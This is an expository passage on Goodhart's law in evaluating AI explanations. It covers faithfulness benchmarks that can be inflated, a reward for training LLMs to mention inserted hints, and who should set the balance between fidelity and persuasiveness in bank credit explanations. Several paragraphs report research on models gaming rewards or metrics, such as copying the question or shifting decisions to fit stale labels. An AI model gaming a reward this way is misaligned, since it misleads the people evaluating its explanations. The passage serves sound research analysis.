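Once people optimize a measure, it may stop tracking what they wanted it to measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The 2022 paper *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* explains how this can happen to scores for explanations. Researchers check that a score tracks quality on the systems that exist at the time. If developers then build new systems mainly to raise the score, nobody knows whether it still tracks quality.

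El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure further becomes useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. The strong form is more likely if very large gaps are not too rare.

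Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are poor targets for optimization. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised both scores sharply without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary text. Even random highlights could then score better than established methods normally do. UNIREX is trained and evaluated on these two measures, so its faithfulness results need confirmation from a different kind of test.

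Researchers also train language models to give more faithful explanations of their own answers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with examples that are more likely to pass tests of faithfulness, because truly faithful examples are unavailable. Any error in the tests can carry over into the training data.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, avoid fixed examples by computing a reward from the model's own behavior. They insert a word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. If the insertion changes the model's answer, the explanation should mention it, and otherwise it should not. With *I* = 1 if the answer changed and *M* = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion, the reward is

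$$r=\mathbf 1[M=I]$$

They balanced the data so that insertions changed the answer half the time. A model that always or never mentions the insertion therefore gets only half of the possible reward. They evaluated the models by the correlation between *I* and *M*. After training on hints, it rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. If *I* and *M* were each 1 in half of the cases, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that they matched about 83% of the time.

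The improvement carried over to new data sets but much less to new kinds of insertion. Llama reached only 0.178 on hints after training on inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer. The models seem to have learned mostly to report particular kinds of influence, not to describe their decisions in general. Cheah and colleagues also labelled which insertions mattered before they trained the model, and did not update the labels as it changed. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels, which would be another case of the model changing to fit the explanation.

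The explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Shortening lowers the risk of a wrong mention but may remove context that readers need. Cheah and colleagues did not measure plausibility or people's preferences, so the effect on persuasiveness is unknown. They checked for one way of gaming the reward, copying large parts of the question, and found no significant increase in such copying.

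### Who should decide?

Yang and colleagues would set the weights according to the application and its users. But an explanation can have several kinds of users. The bank's officers prefer the missed-payment rule, while the applicants it misleads have the most to lose. If the officers set the weights, their approval could outweigh the applicants' need for a true reason.

The organization providing an explanation may also gain from persuading people. *Explainable Recommendation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2025) optimizes explanations of product recommendations to be both informative and persuasive, and notes that a detailed description may not motivate a purchase. It looks for a Pareto-optimal balance instead of fixing the weights in advance, which removes an arbitrary choice. However, a shop still benefits from persuasiveness in ways its customers may not.

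Someone who has nothing to gain from persuading users should therefore probably set the minimum fidelity, and users should choose among the explanations that meet it. For credit refusals, the law already requires accurate reasons. Users can judge whether an explanation is clear and useful to them, but the experiments on persuasion show that they are poor judges of whether it is true of the model. Developers can measure fidelity, preferably with a test they did not use in training.

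Once explanations meet the minimum, users' preferences are a good guide for choosing among them. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives people a set of Pareto-optimal suggestions to choose from according to their preferences and constraints. One applicant may find it easier to pay off a debt and another to wait for a raise, and both suggestions can be true of the same model.

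The bank can also make the postcode rule more persuasive without changing the rule. It could show the officers the ten applicants whose postcode and payment record point to different decisions, so they can see that the model's decision matches the postcode every time. If this convinced five more officers, the rule's persuasiveness would rise from 0.3 to 0.8 and its average score to 0.90, equal to the missed-payment rule's. Its fidelity would still be perfect.
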